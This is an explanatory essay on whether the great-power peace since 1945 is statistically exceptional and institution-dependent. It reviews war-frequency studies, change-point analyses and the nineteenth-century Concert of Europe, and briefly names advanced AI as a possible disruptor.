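# Great-power peace and rising prosperity since 1945: how unusual they are and how easily they could end

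## The claim and the terms it depends on

The historian John Lewis Gaddis calls the decades since 1945 the Long Peace, a period in which the world's strongest states have fought no major war against one another. It followed two world wars in thirty-one years. Since 1945, average incomes in the richest countries have also risen faster than before and fallen less often. Scholars disagree about why this happened and whether the causes are still at work.

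One answer is that peace and growth came from arrangements that governments set up or rebuilt after 1945: alliances such as the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the United Nations Charter, common rules for trade, and domestic bargains between employers, workers and the state. On this view, peace and growth last only as long as these arrangements do, and a powerful enough technology could undo them. The argument has four steps.

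1. The period since 1945 differs from what came before, both in the absence of great-power war and in the pace and steadiness of growth in rich countries. It would count against this step if the old rate of war would often produce a gap of eight decades by luck, or if earlier centuries contained comparable stretches.
2. Specific institutions explain the difference, and a long-run trend does not. It would count against this if the improvement began well before 1945 and carried on at the same pace, or if countries outside the institutions did just as well.
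3. Those institutions can fail. The contrary evidence would be a record of severe shocks, including the loss of a leading sponsor, that they survived without anyone repairing them.
4. A sufficiently powerful technology could make them fail. The candidate is advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most economically or militarily important mental work at least as well as people. This step would be in trouble if earlier technologies of similar force, nuclear weapons above all, had left the institutions standing or even strengthened them.

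The conclusion depends on all four steps. Someone who gives each step a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, should give the whole argument about a 24 percent chance.

### What counts as a great-power war

A great power is one of the few states with the military and economic strength to fight any other state. There is no official list, but most statistical work uses the one kept by the Correlates of War project, an academic collection of data on wars since 1816. *The Long Peace* (Siverson and Ward 2002) reproduces that list, which had seven members in 2000: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. The United States joined the list in 1898 and China in 1950. Austria-Hungary dropped out in 1918, and Germany and Japan left in 1945 and returned in 1991.

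A great-power war is direct fighting between the armed forces of two or more of these states. The Correlates of War project also requires at least 1,000 battle deaths for any war between states. Soviet and Chinese border troops killed one another on the Ussuri River in 1969, but too few died for the clash to count as a war. Proxy wars, which great powers wage through allies or clients, do not count as great-power wars either.

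Whether the great-power peace began in 1945 or 1953 depends on whether China was a great power during the Korean War. Chinese troops entered the war in October 1950 and fought American, British and French soldiers until the armistice of July 1953. The Correlates of War project counts China as a great power from the Communist victory onwards. But J. David Singer, the project's founder, questioned China's status when writing about the Long Peace, and confined the analysis to a "central system" that excluded it. Siverson and Ward reasonably object that this criterion seems to have been adjusted to make the peace long enough. Commentators also disagree. A writer in The Japan Times (2021) dates the absence of great-power war from 1953, while the political scientist Graham Allison counts from Japan's surrender in September 1945. The earlier date also requires discounting the Soviet pilots who secretly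 fought American ones over Korea.

The rule for deciding whether China was a great power in 1950 should also apply to Japan in 1904, when it went to war with Russia. A historian who excludes China to keep the modern peace unbroken should be ready to exclude Japan too, in which case the years from 1871 to 1914 also count as a long peace. The table lists the consequences.

| Great powers at the time of fighting | Current peace begins | Length by 2026 | Longest earlier gap since 1815 |
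|---|---|---|---|
| Neither Japan in 1904 nor China in 1950 | 1945 | 81 years | 43 years (1871–1914) |
| Both | 1953 | 73 years | 38 years (1815–1853) |
| China but not Japan | 1953 | 73 years | 43 years (1871–1914) |

So the choice of boundary changes the starting date by eight years, but in every row the present gap is still the longest since 1815 by a wide margin.

Other measures are far more sensitive to the same choice. Siverson and Ward added up the months that pairs of major powers spent at war with each other, counting each pair separately. They found 77.9 months between 1816 and 1913 and 99.2 months between 1947 and 2000, and concluded that the nineteenth century saw less major-power war than the supposed Long Peace. Every one of those 99.2 months comes from Korea. Strike China from the list in 1950 and the modern total is zero. (The count is also slightly too high, because it starts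 the American-Chinese war in June 1950, four months before Chinese troops arrived.)

Their other main finding concerns how rare a long peace is. They took every pair of major powers from 1816 to 2000, which gave 2,660 pair-years of peace, and counted the stretches of 42 consecutive peaceful years, the length of the Cold War, which they date from 1947 to 1989. There were 881, or about a third. Their table mistakenly credits Britain and Japan with forty such stretches within a single decade, but correcting this only lowers the share to 32 percent. By contrast, they quote the political scientist Jack Levy's estimate, based on the previous five centuries, that the chance of no war among the leading states over 44 years was about 0.005.

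The figures of a third and one in two hundred describe different events. The higher figure is about single pairs of states. Britain and Austria-Hungary stayed at peace with each other for 99 years, but that did not stop either from fighting other states. The Long Peace is a claim about all the pairs at once, ten of them for most of the Cold War, which is much harder to achieve. The comparison with 42-year stretches was fair to the literature of its day, but the peace continued after 1989, and the gap that now needs explaining is nearly twice as long. The critique's warning that the result depends on which states are counted still holds. If only the United States and Russia count, as in several of the studies that Siverson and Ward reviewed, there is no change in 1945 to explain, because those two have never gone to war with each other.

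### What the claim leaves out

The world as a whole has not been peaceful since 1945. *Wars since 1945*, an introduction to the subject in a German journal of contemporary history, points out that Europe's "Cold War" was anything but cold for Koreans, Vietnamese, Cambodians, Afghans, Angolans, Ethiopians and most Arab peoples, among many others. The wars in Korea and Vietnam alone killed millions. In a passage quoted by E-International Relations, Gaddis himself listed the period's limited wars and its revolutionary, ethnic, religious and civil violence, and asked whether it was not "stretching things a bit" to call it peace. The name refers only to the stability of relations among the strongest states.

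The claim therefore excludes civil wars, wars of independence, proxy wars, and wars between a great power and a weaker state, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. This exclusion is defensible because a war between great powers could kill far more people than any other kind of war. But it could also make the superpowers seem to have prevented fighting that they only moved to other people's countries.

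The violence that the claim excludes has been getting worse lately. *How long will Asia's 'long peace' last?* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites Peace Research Institute Oslo figures showing 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since records began in 1946, with about 245,000 battle deaths. Eight of the conflicts were directly between states, twice as many as the year before and also a record. War can become more common overall while the great powers remain at peace, so evidence about one trend is of little use in judging the other.

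### Trends and institutions

Step 2 depends on a distinction between two kinds of cause, trends and institutions. A trend keeps having its effect whatever governments do. For example, if industry and commerce have made conquest a poor way to get rich, it remains a poor way even under foolish leaders. An institution is an arrangement that somebody has to maintain. An alliance, for instance, deters attack only while its members pay for their forces and believe one another's promises.

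Whether a trend or institutions made great-power war less likely matters after a shock, such as a depression or even a war. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a great-power war was 2 percent a year before 1945 and has been 0.5 percent since. If a trend lowered it, the yearly chance returns to 0.5 percent after the shock because the underlying cause never stopped, and the chance of a great-power war over the next fifty years is about 22 percent. If institutions lowered it and the shock destroys them, the yearly chance returns to 2 percent and the fifty-year chance is about 64 percent.

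Recovery is still possible in the second case. The founders of the postwar order built it after the League of Nations had failed and much of Europe lay in ruins. But they had to choose to do so, and another generation might not, or might take thirty years to do it. Graham Allison illustrated this view in conversation with Mecklin (2025), in *Harvard’s Graham Allison on the second Trump administration*, by comparing the order to a dam that holds back events that would otherwise have happened. He called it fragile and in need of constant strengthening.

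Some causes have features of both. Nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons, and in that respect deterrence (preventing an attack by ensuring that the attacker would lose more than it could gain) resembles a trend. Yet arsenals, command systems and the habit of restraint need upkeep. Trends can also support institutions, since rich countries can more easily pay for alliances and welfare states. The useful question is how much of the peace would remain if governments stopped maintaining anything, and the answer could be anywhere from none of it to nearly all.

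### Who holds which view

Gaddis set the terms of the debate in "The Long Peace", a 1986 article in *International Security*. Gaddis wrote, as quoted in International Policy Digest, that the Cold War had "produced the longest period of stability in relations among the great powers" that the century had known. Gaddis attributed this stability to the rivalry itself: two superpowers, nuclear weapons, reconnaissance that let each side watch the other, and a willingness to put survival ahead of ideology. The psychologist Steven Pinker sees the peace as part of a centuries-long decline in violence. The historian Azar Gat dates the start of war's decline to industrialisation, when producing and trading began to pay better than conquering. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller found no general decline in the rate of war and told 80,000 Hours that the risk remains high and depends mostly on the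 nature of the international orders of the day. Others, including the historian Patrick Cohrs, credit the postwar order. Cohrs (2026) describes a liberal order that took shape, met powerful competitors, was renewed in more durable form and now faces external and internal threats.

Pinker and Gat accept step 1 and dispute step 2. Braumoeller disputes step 1, at least if it means that war has become permanently less likely, but his emphasis on international orders fits step 2 fairly well. Gaddis is harder to place, because the balance between two superpowers that he points to was neither a long-run trend nor something anyone set up on purpose. That balance ended in 1991, and 35 of the 81 years since 1945 came afterward, so it cannot be the whole explanation for the peace.

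*The End of the Longest Peace?*, Allison's essay in *Foreign Affairs* of November 2025, is the fullest recent statement of the institutional view. It sums up the postwar security order in three numbers: 80 years without a war between great powers, 80 years without the use of a nuclear weapon in war, and only nine states with nuclear arsenals, although more than 100 have the means to build them. The essay attributes this record partly to luck but mainly to American leaders who had lived through the Second World War and set out to prevent a third. It also says that the peace enabled world output to grow fifteen-fold, but it doesn't estimate how much output would have grown otherwise, so the claim that peace brought prosperity needs evidence from elsewhere.

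Allison used to argue nearly the opposite. In *The Myth of the Liberal Order* (Foreign Affairs, 2018), he wrote that the Cold War, not a liberal order, defined the first four of seven peaceful decades, and he quoted Gaddis's remark that the nations of the time had "lucked into a system of international relations". When defenders of the liberal order replied, Allison repeated the point at History News Network and called it the most inconvenient fact for them.

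The two positions are closer than they look. The 2018 criticism was of the *liberal* order. The security order described in 2025 includes nuclear deterrence and the alliances formed in response to the Soviet threat, and the later essay states outright that without that threat there would have been no NATO and no Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to rebuild Western Europe. But reconciling the positions this way makes step 2 very hard to refute, because if "order" includes deterrence and the balance of power, almost everything that happened after 1945 counts as an institution. Testing step 2 requires naming a particular arrangement and looking at what happened where or when it was missing.

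On step 3, Allison's essay lists five dangers: fading memory of great-power war, the rise of China alongside a resentful Russia, the shrinking American share of the world economy, military overextension, and bitter division at home. Wertheim (2026) supports the last in *The End of Primacy Without Pain*, finding that American foreign policy has taken on more demanding aims while Americans want more attention to their own affairs. These dangers are reasons to expect strain on the institutions, but they don't show that the institutions are breaking. The essay also overstates the economic danger. It gives the American share of world output as a half in 1945, a quarter at the end of the Cold War, and a seventh today, but the seventh is adjusted for price differences between countries. At market exchange rates, the share is still about a quarter.

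## Ninety-five wars: is the peace since 1945 a statistical exception?

Even if nothing about world politics had changed in 1945, the great powers would sometimes have gone decades without fighting one another. The argument therefore starts with how often luck alone would produce a gap of eighty years. Under the constant-risk hypothesis, the yearly chance of a major war has never changed and the Long Peace is luck, while under the durable-peace hypothesis, something after 1945 lowered that chance.

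### How often the great powers used to fight

The simplest test is to calculate how likely a long gap between great-power wars would be if the old rate of such wars still held. In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller started from an average of about two great-power wars a century, or 2 percent a year. If each year has a 98 percent chance of peace, independent of other years, the chance of 77 peaceful years in a row, from 1945 to 2022, is 0.98^77, or about 21 percent. For the 81 years to 2026 it is about 19 percent, so a gap this long would not be very surprising at the old rate.

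Jack Levy's estimate, by contrast, makes the peace look exceptional, putting the probability of even 44 years of peace at 0.5 percent. If the chance of a great-power war were 2 percent a year, that probability would be 41 percent. Levy's figure is so much lower because it implies a rate of about 11 percent a year, or a great-power war roughly every nine years. Both rates supposedly summarise several centuries of European and world history, so they must be based on different sets of wars.

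Siverson and Ward list nine wars that began between 1816 and 1945 and had a major power on each side.

| Wars that set the old rate | Yearly chance | Chance of no war in 44 years | Chance of no war in 81 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy's estimate, past five centuries | 11% | 0.5% | 0.006% |
| All nine wars, 1816–1945 | 7% | 4% | 0.3% |
| The nine minus the Soviet-Japanese border wars of 1938 and 1939 | 5% | 9% | 1% |
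| Two wars a century | 2% | 41% | 19% |
| The two world wars only, 1816–1945 | 1.5% | 51% | 28% |

If every direct war between great powers counts, whatever its size, the nine-war row applies, and 81 years of peace would be roughly a 1-in-300 event. Counting Korea as a tenth war shortens the peace to 73 years but barely changes the probability (0.4 percent). A rate of 2 percent a year fits only the very largest wars. The claim that luck would produce the Long Peace one time in five is therefore about the absence of another world war, and by that standard the peace between 1815 and 1914 was longer, at 99 years.

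The 1-in-300 figure overstates how unusual the peace is, though. The formula assumes that wars arrive independently, but four of the nine fell between 1853 and 1871, and clustering makes long gaps between wars more likely. The choice of period also exaggerates the result, because people noticed the Long Peace for its length, and the count starts right after the deadliest war on record. The real odds are probably between 1 in 300 and 1 in 5, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

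### Two centuries of simulated wars

Nine or ten wars are too few for a more elaborate analysis, so most researchers study wars between states of every kind. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) tests a model that the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s. In this model, wars begin at random, with the same chance of a new one every year. Their sizes follow a power law, meaning that the share of wars with at least *x* deaths is inversely proportional to a fixed power of *x*. Nothing in the model changes over time, so it is a precise version of the constant-risk hypothesis for interstate wars in general.

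The Correlates of War list contains 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003, with a new one beginning every 1.91 years on average. Battle deaths range from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths, Clauset estimated a power-law exponent of 1.53, which means that wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. Statistical tests showed that both the sizes of the wars and the intervals between them could plausibly have come from Clauset's model.

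Clauset then used the model to generate alternative histories:

1. Keep the 95 starting dates as they were.
2. Give each war a death toll drawn at random from the 95 real ones, returning the toll to the pool after each draw. The toll of the Second World War can therefore turn up in 1850, or twice, or never.
3. Count the "large" wars, meaning those with at least 26,625 deaths, the threshold for the deadliest quarter of the real list.
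4. Repeat many times and see how often a simulated history contains a lull like the postwar one.

In the historical record, 19 large wars began between 1823 and 1939, one every 6.2 years. Ten of them began between 1914 and 1939. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years, but 62 percent of the simulated histories contained a lull at least as long and as quiet. A burst of violence like that of 1914 to 1939 was rarer, but still appeared in 11 percent of them.

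The 62 percent is the chance of such a lull somewhere in 181 years, which is the right figure if the period was singled out only because it was quiet. But there were independent reasons to expect a change in 1945, when governments founded the United Nations and the first nuclear weapons appeared, so the chance that the particular years from 1940 to 2003 would be this quiet also matters. At least 38 of the 95 wars began in those years, and each has about a one-in-four chance of drawing a large toll, so one would expect nine or ten large wars. The chance of five or fewer is only about 5 percent. This figure somewhat favors the durable-peace hypothesis, since the record itself helped to suggest the date.

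Clauset also asked how long the lull would have to last to count as significant evidence of change. He continued the simulations past 2003 with new wars at the old rate, and extended the real count of large wars at its slower postwar pace. It took about another hundred years for 95 percent of the simulated totals to exceed the real one. Even with no large wars anywhere after 2003, reaching that threshold would take only a few decades less. The wait is long partly because the test counts wars from 1823, so the peace has to last long enough to offset the many large wars of 1914 to 1939.

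If the risk of war is constant, Clauset's estimate of the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43 percent per century. A rough calculation starts with the 52 or so wars that begin per century, 28 of which pass 7,061 deaths. The power law gives each of those 28 a 1.6 percent chance of reaching 16.6 million deaths. That averages 0.46 such wars per century, which means a 37 percent chance of at least one. Clauset's figure is higher, probably because it averages over many re-estimated versions of the curve, some of which make extremely deadly wars more likely.

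### Why heavy tails hide change

War deaths have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few wars are so large that they account for most of the deaths. In Clauset's comparison, if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today, 180 million of them would stand 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring these people in random order could go a very long time without meeting a giant, and would learn little from that about how many giants there were. Similarly, sixty years without a gigantic war is weak evidence that such wars have become less likely.

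A test that cannot easily detect a change will usually show none even when there is one, so finding no change is only weak evidence that nothing has changed. Clauset accepts that 95 wars are a modest sample and that the results cannot rule out a new, safer era, but concludes that any shift "cannot have been a dramatic" one.

Even that conclusion is too strong for great-power war. Wars with great powers on both sides make up only about a tenth of the 95. If they had stopped altogether in 1945, the total number of interstate wars would have fallen by about a tenth, too little for any test to detect in a list this short. The simulations also ignore who is fighting, so the war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s counts as one large war, just as a war between the United States and China would. Clauset suggests that peace among the mainly European powers may have coincided with more frequent wars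 in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, leaving the world total unchanged. If so, the risk of war could have stayed constant for the world as a whole while the risk of great-power war fell sharply, and the idea of a Long Peace requires only that second change.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who study extreme risks, looked for change over a far longer period, from the year 60 to 2015. They found none in either the timing or the size of wars, according to *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020). Cirillo and Taleb's data set is not public, so others cannot check how it handles the difficulty of counting the dead in ancient wars. No war can kill more people than are alive, so a power law must fail above some size, and they adjusted for this. Fagan and colleagues tried the same adjustment on modern data and found that it made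 little difference, since no recorded war has come close to the limit. But estimates of the chance of a war far deadlier than any in history depend heavily on the size at which the power law starts to fail, which the data do not show.

### The search for a turning point

Several teams have looked for a change-point, a date at which the statistical behaviour of the series appears to change, instead of testing whether the risk is constant. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) modelled the death tolls of all 95 wars, including the smaller ones that do not fit the power law. They concluded that the series was less constant than earlier work had suggested and that 1950 was the most likely date of a change for the better.

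Cunen and Hjort (2020), in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, describe "considerable uncertainty" around the date of the change, with 1939 and 1965 also likely candidates. The new alliances and the United Nations would fit reasonably well as causes of a change in 1950, but none of them existed in 1939, and by 1965 they were about fifteen or twenty years old.

Cunen and Hjort tried to narrow the range of dates by adding the frequency of the word "anti-war" in Google's collection of scanned books, on the theory that attitudes and death tolls changed together. The word frequency alone put the change in 1962. However, they excluded the years before 1914, which removed the clearest jump in the series, because they assumed this jump was not the change they were looking for. They present the exercise as an illustration of a method, and it adds little to the case for any particular date.

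The year 1965 came from an earlier analysis by Nils Lid Hjort, in a University of Oslo blog post responding to a lecture by Clauset in January 2018. Hjort took the 51 wars above 7,061 deaths and looked for the date that split them into the two most different groups. The split fell in February 1965, when the Correlates of War data start a new phase of the Vietnam War, leaving 37 wars before it and 14 after. The later wars were smaller, and a standard test gave a p-value of 0.007, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 7 times in 1,000.

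The p-value of 0.007 overstates the evidence because Hjort picked 1965 after looking at the death tolls. With 51 wars there are 50 places to cut the list, and the largest of 50 differences will often look impressive even when nothing has changed. Hjort's general test for a shift at any date did not reject the hypothesis of no change, and a version designed to detect a single break gave a p-value of 0.06. Hjort still reads the evidence as pointing to a decline, which is reasonable, but 0.06 describes the strength of that evidence much better than 0.007.

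In the same analysis, Hjort's power-law exponent is 1.45 before 1965 and 1.93 after. Under the earlier exponent, a war that passes 7,061 deaths has about a 1-in-33 chance of growing as deadly as the Second World War. Under the later one, the chance is about 1 in 1,300. The difference between the exponents is barely detectable in the data, but it changes the risk of a catastrophic war by a factor of forty.

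Fagan and colleagues let the number of change-points vary as well as their dates. Their algorithm cuts the time-ordered list of wars into segments, scores how well the wars in each segment fit together, and adds a penalty for each cut so that it doesn't find changes everywhere. They first tested two versions of it on simulated data. When the data contained no change, the more conservative version still found one in about 45 percent of trials, and the other found three or more in about 64 percent. They therefore trusted only the dates on which both versions agreed.

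In the Correlates of War data on all wars, including civil and colonial ones, their method detected changes in 1913 and 1946. In a second data set, by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch, the two versions gave no date in common for the raw death tolls, though there were candidate dates before the First World War and after the Second. Across all their analyses, changes clustered around 1910 to 1950, with weaker signs of change in the 1830s and clearer ones in the 1990s.

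Change-points on both sides of the world wars support the durable-peace hypothesis less than they seem to, because we would also expect them if 1914 to 1945 was an exception and the world then returned to normal. Fagan and colleagues make a similar point when they say their results support the Long Peace by way of an argument for the "great violence" before it. Showing that the postwar period is unusually peaceful also requires comparing it with the nineteenth century.

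### Deaths, or deaths per person?

Some of the disagreement comes from whether wars are measured by their death tolls or by the share of the world's population they killed. The world had about 1 billion people in 1800 and about 6 billion in 2000, so a war with the same death toll killed one-sixth as large a share of humanity in 2000 as in 1800. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, analysed 570 civil and interstate wars from 1816 to 2007 both ways. For each possible turning point, he estimated the probability that wars above various sizes made up a smaller share of all wars afterwards. The average probability of a decline never rose above 0.37 with raw death tolls, but with deaths divided by world population it passed 0.66, the level he treats as fairly good evidence, for every turning point from 1940 onwards, with 1947 the most likely turning point.

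Michael Spagat and van Weezel had found the same pattern with a different method: a downward shift in 1950, but only when war deaths are measured per head of world population.

Clauset objects to dividing war deaths by world population because this assumes that every additional person anywhere adds equally to the violence of every war, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more deadly. There is little evidence for this, and because population has grown so much, the division nearly always produces a decline. The argument for using deaths per head is that they measure the risk to a randomly chosen person, which people care about. Criminologists compare countries by murders per head for the same reason.

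Both sides are right about their own question, but population is mostly irrelevant to whether great powers have become less likely to fight. Dividing deaths by population changes the apparent size of each war but not the number of wars. A third world war with 20 million battle deaths would be smaller per head than the second, but it would not be a sign of progress. Results that appear only in per-head figures should therefore carry little weight in judging the first step of the argument.

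### The wars that the standard list leaves out

A more basic problem is that the Correlates of War list makes the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was, which hides any later improvement. Before 1920, it generally counts a war as interstate only if Britain and France recognised both sides as states. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, points out that the list therefore contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, at the height of European conquest. The list also begins just after the Napoleonic Wars.

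Spagat and colleagues used a newer data set, Project Mars, which covers 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. A war qualifies if organised armies fought each other directly and at least 500 people died on the battlefield, whether or not anyone recognised the armies' governments. From 1800 to 1950, an average of 1.34 of these wars began each year. At that rate, 82 would have been expected to begin between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. If the true rate had not changed, the chance of so few would be less than 1 in 10,000.

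The evidence is weaker for bigger wars. Among wars with more deaths than the median of 4,178, one would expect 40 after 1950, and there were 28, which has a probability of about 0.03. For the deadliest quarter, there was no good evidence of a slowdown. Spagat and colleagues attribute this to the small number of wars. They calculate that even for the above-median wars, their test would miss a 30 percent fall in the rate more than half the time. This is a fair defence, but the Long Peace concerns wars in the deadliest quarter, so the overwhelming result for all wars doesn't necessarily apply to them.

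It is also unclear whether 1950 was the turning point. An average of about 1.5 conventional wars began each year in the nineteenth century, 1.04 from 1900 to 1950, and 0.8 after that, so most of the fall happened before the postwar institutions existed. When Spagat and colleagues compared the period after 1950 with only the first half of the century, the p-value rose to 0.07. Part of the early fall may have happened because colonial armies ran out of independent territories to conquer. But a decline already under way in 1900 is at least as consistent with a long-run trend as with an effect of the postwar institutions.

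Spagat and colleagues make a separate, historical case for 1950. They argue that both sides learned from the Korean War to fight limited wars. North Korea tried to take the South by force and failed, then the United States and its allies tried to take the North and failed. After that, the superpowers were warier of using armies to overturn the status quo. This is plausible, but the researchers already had statistical reasons to look at 1950, and they say they don't attempt a full explanation.

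The replies to Clauset are also less independent of one another than their apparent agreement suggests. Fagan and van Weezel worked on several of these studies, Hjort and Cunen worked on the others, and all except the Project Mars study used Correlates of War data in some form.

### Clashes and escalation

Braumoeller instead measured how often states that had a realistic chance of fighting used force against each other. *Only the Dead* counts clashes in which both sides used force and divides the total by the number of "politically relevant" pairs of states, giving most weight to neighbours and to pairs that include a great power. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any other period since the early nineteenth century except the world wars. The rate fell only around the end of the Cold War, to a level similar to that of the late 1800s. Braumoeller also found no date at which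 wars, once begun, became significantly less deadly.

Because he relied on Correlates of War data, the early nineteenth-century rate is largely a rate for Europe, and a worldwide figure might well have been higher. That gap doesn't affect the record for the Cold War, when states clashed frequently but the great powers avoided war with each other after Korea. If the risk of great-power war did fall in this period, it was probably because a smaller share of clashes grew into wars.

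In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied how wars grow by comparing each year's deaths with the previous year's in conflicts from 1946 to 2008. The most common result was no change, partly because the compilers of the data often spread a war's total deaths evenly over its years. Otherwise, increases and decreases were about equally likely. In any further year of fighting, a conflict had roughly a 10 percent chance of becoming about twice as deadly and a 1 percent chance of becoming ten or more times as deadly.

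They then simulated wars with and without these jumps. The simulations of interstate war produced too few very large wars when fighting continued at its initial intensity, but closely matched the real sizes when escalation was included. On this account, most large wars are ordinary wars that escalated. Escalation may also explain the heavy tail, because repeated multiplication by random amounts produces a few enormous results.

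The researchers found that civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very deadly, but interstate wars did not. This may be because rebels run short of people and money, while states can raise taxes, conscript soldiers and bring in allies, as they did in 1914. A war between states that has already killed a million people seems as likely to escalate further as to de-escalate.

The finding about interstate wars rests on only 97 yearly changes from 18 conflicts. To match the sizes of real interstate wars, the researchers also had to start the simulated wars at twenty times the intensity of civil wars and let them escalate twice a year, and they could not check either choice directly. More importantly, the data begin after a war has started and include almost no fighting between great powers, so they can't show whether governments with nuclear weapons stop a border clash from becoming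 a war. For smaller states, though, the result is a good reason not to dismiss a war because it began small, especially if great powers are arming the two sides.

### From the record to a forecast

None of these tests gives the probability that the durable-peace hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule can, but it requires a starting estimate. Suppose that someone who knows the arguments on both sides, but not how long the peace has lasted, gives the constant-risk hypothesis a 65 percent chance and the durable-peace hypothesis 35 percent. Suppose also that the annual risk of war is 2 percent under constant risk and 0.4 percent under durable peace.

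The chance of 77 peaceful years is 21 percent under the constant-risk hypothesis and 73 percent under the durable-peace hypothesis. Multiplying each hypothesis's starting estimate by its probability of producing this gap gives 0.137 for constant risk and 0.257 for durable peace. Rescaled to add up to 100 percent, these become 35 percent and 65 percent, which reverses the starting odds.

Over the next 77 years, the chance of at least one great-power war is 79 percent under constant risk and 27 percent under durable peace. Weighting the two hypotheses by their updated probabilities gives a 45 percent chance. Counting the peace through 2026 and forecasting to the end of 2100 lowers this to 43 percent. Starting with an 80 percent probability of constant risk raises it to 53 percent, and starting with 40 percent lowers it to 34 percent.

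The forecast looks stable only because the two rates stayed fixed. If the old rate was 7 percent a year, as the list of nine wars implies, constant risk predicts the long gap so badly that the probability of constant risk drops to 2 percent or less. Even so, if the new rate is still a fifth of the old one, it is now 1.4 percent a year, and the chance of a great-power war by 2100 rises to about 65 percent. Part of the increase is because this forecast would include much smaller wars than the world wars. The rest comes from the assumption that the rate fell to a fifth of its old level.

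The length of the peace isn't enough to estimate the yearly risk of a great-power war precisely. A yearly risk of 0.1 percent would produce 81 peaceful years 92 percent of the time, and a risk of 1.4 percent would do so 32 percent of the time. The record therefore favours the lower figure by less than three to one, yet the chance of a great-power war by 2100 is 7 percent at the lower risk and 65 percent at the higher. Showing that the risk fell after 1945 is much easier than showing how far it fell, and a narrower forecast requires examining what lowered it.

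## The great-power peace of 1815 to 1914 and how it ended

Between 1815 and 1914, Europe's great powers twice went about four decades without fighting one another. The first peace lasted 39 years, from Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo in 1815 until Britain and France joined the Ottoman Empire's war against Russia in 1854. The second lasted 43 years, from the end of the Franco-Prussian War in 1871 until August 1914. These are the closest comparisons for the present peace, and historians can study why they ended.

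The dates are open to dispute. The better end date for the earlier peace is 1854, because no great power fought another until the Crimean War. Charles Kegley, one of the political scientists whom Siverson and Ward criticise, ends it in 1848, after 33 years, but that was a year of revolutions within states. The later peace is unbroken only if Japan doesn't count as a great power in 1904, when it went to war with Russia.

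Four great-power wars began between 1853 and 1870: the Crimean War, France against Austria in 1859, Prussia against Austria in 1866, and Prussia against France in 1870. A good explanation of the nineteenth-century peace should also account for these wars.

### The Concert of Europe

The main institutional explanation for the peace after 1815 is the Concert of Europe, an understanding among the great powers that they would manage the continent's disputes together. Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia, which had beaten Napoleon, founded it and admitted France in 1818. Germany later took Prussia's place, and Italy joined. The Concert had no headquarters, staff or voting procedure. Lascurettes (2017), in *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today*, reduces it to four rules:

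1. The great powers have a special status, and they alone settle the terms of peace in Europe.
2. No great power changes the map by itself. It needs the consent of the others, or must at least consult them.
3. When a dispute arises, the powers meet.
4. They favour conservative monarchies over revolutionary governments.

The Belgian crisis of 1830 shows how this worked. The Belgians rebelled against the Dutch king, whose enlarged kingdom was meant to be a buffer against France. France sympathised with the rebels, while Russia, Prussia and Austria disliked revolutions on principle. Any of them might have sent troops, but ambassadors of the five powers met in London and agreed, after long argument, on an independent and neutral Belgium under a new king.

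Unwritten habits supported the rules. The powers avoided humiliating one another in public, and each let the others lead in their own regions. Russia repeatedly held back from exploiting Ottoman weakness when its partners objected.

Some realist scholars, who explain world politics by power and self-interest, think the Concert was just an ordinary balance of power described in noble language. Lascurettes replies that balance-of-power thinking had already dominated European diplomacy for at least a hundred years without producing comparable restraint. That is a good answer, although war-weariness could also explain some of the restraint, since the statesmen of 1815 had just lived through more than two decades of war.

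The fourth rule caused the first serious split. After liberal revolutions in Spain and Naples in 1820, Austria, Russia and Prussia claimed a general right to reverse revolutions by force if they threatened other states. Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, would accept intervention only as an exception, judged case by case. The regular congresses of monarchs and foreign ministers ended in 1822, but the powers went on meeting whenever a crisis arose (Defence-in-Depth, *The Concert of Europe*, 2014).

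Lascurettes places the real break in the middle of the century. The revolutions of 1848 drove the last of the Concert's founders from office, including Prince Metternich of Austria. Their successors had less experience of working together and depended more on public opinion, which made concessions to unpopular foreign governments harder to defend. Britain and France then defeated Russia in the Crimea and imposed humiliating peace terms. Russia did not intervene when Prussia changed Europe's borders by force in the 1860s.

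EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, dates the decline later. It treats the Congress of Paris, which ended the Crimean War in 1856, as the Concert's high point, because the war had stayed local and the powers settled it together. Judging by how often the powers met, the decline may have been even slower. Lascurettes lists 26 congresses and conferences between 1814 and 1913. Twenty-four had begun by 1885, about one every three years. Only two more took place before the First World War, on Morocco in 1906 and on the Balkans in 1912 and 1913.

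The Concert is therefore a plausible cause of the peace from 1815 to 1854, but a poor explanation for the longer peace after 1871. By then the powers had broken the rule against changing borders unilaterally, and from the mid-1880s they seldom met. If institutions alone explained peace, the second period should have been shorter than the first.

### Did industry make war unprofitable?

Azar Gat argues that industrial growth was already making war less attractive. In an essay for the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, he observes that the three longest peaces in the modern great-power system began in 1815, 1871 and 1945, and that two of them came before nuclear weapons. By his count, industrialising countries fought about a third as often between 1815 and 1914 as in previous centuries. Austria and Prussia, neither of them a democracy, fought between a third and a quarter as many wars as in the century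 before.

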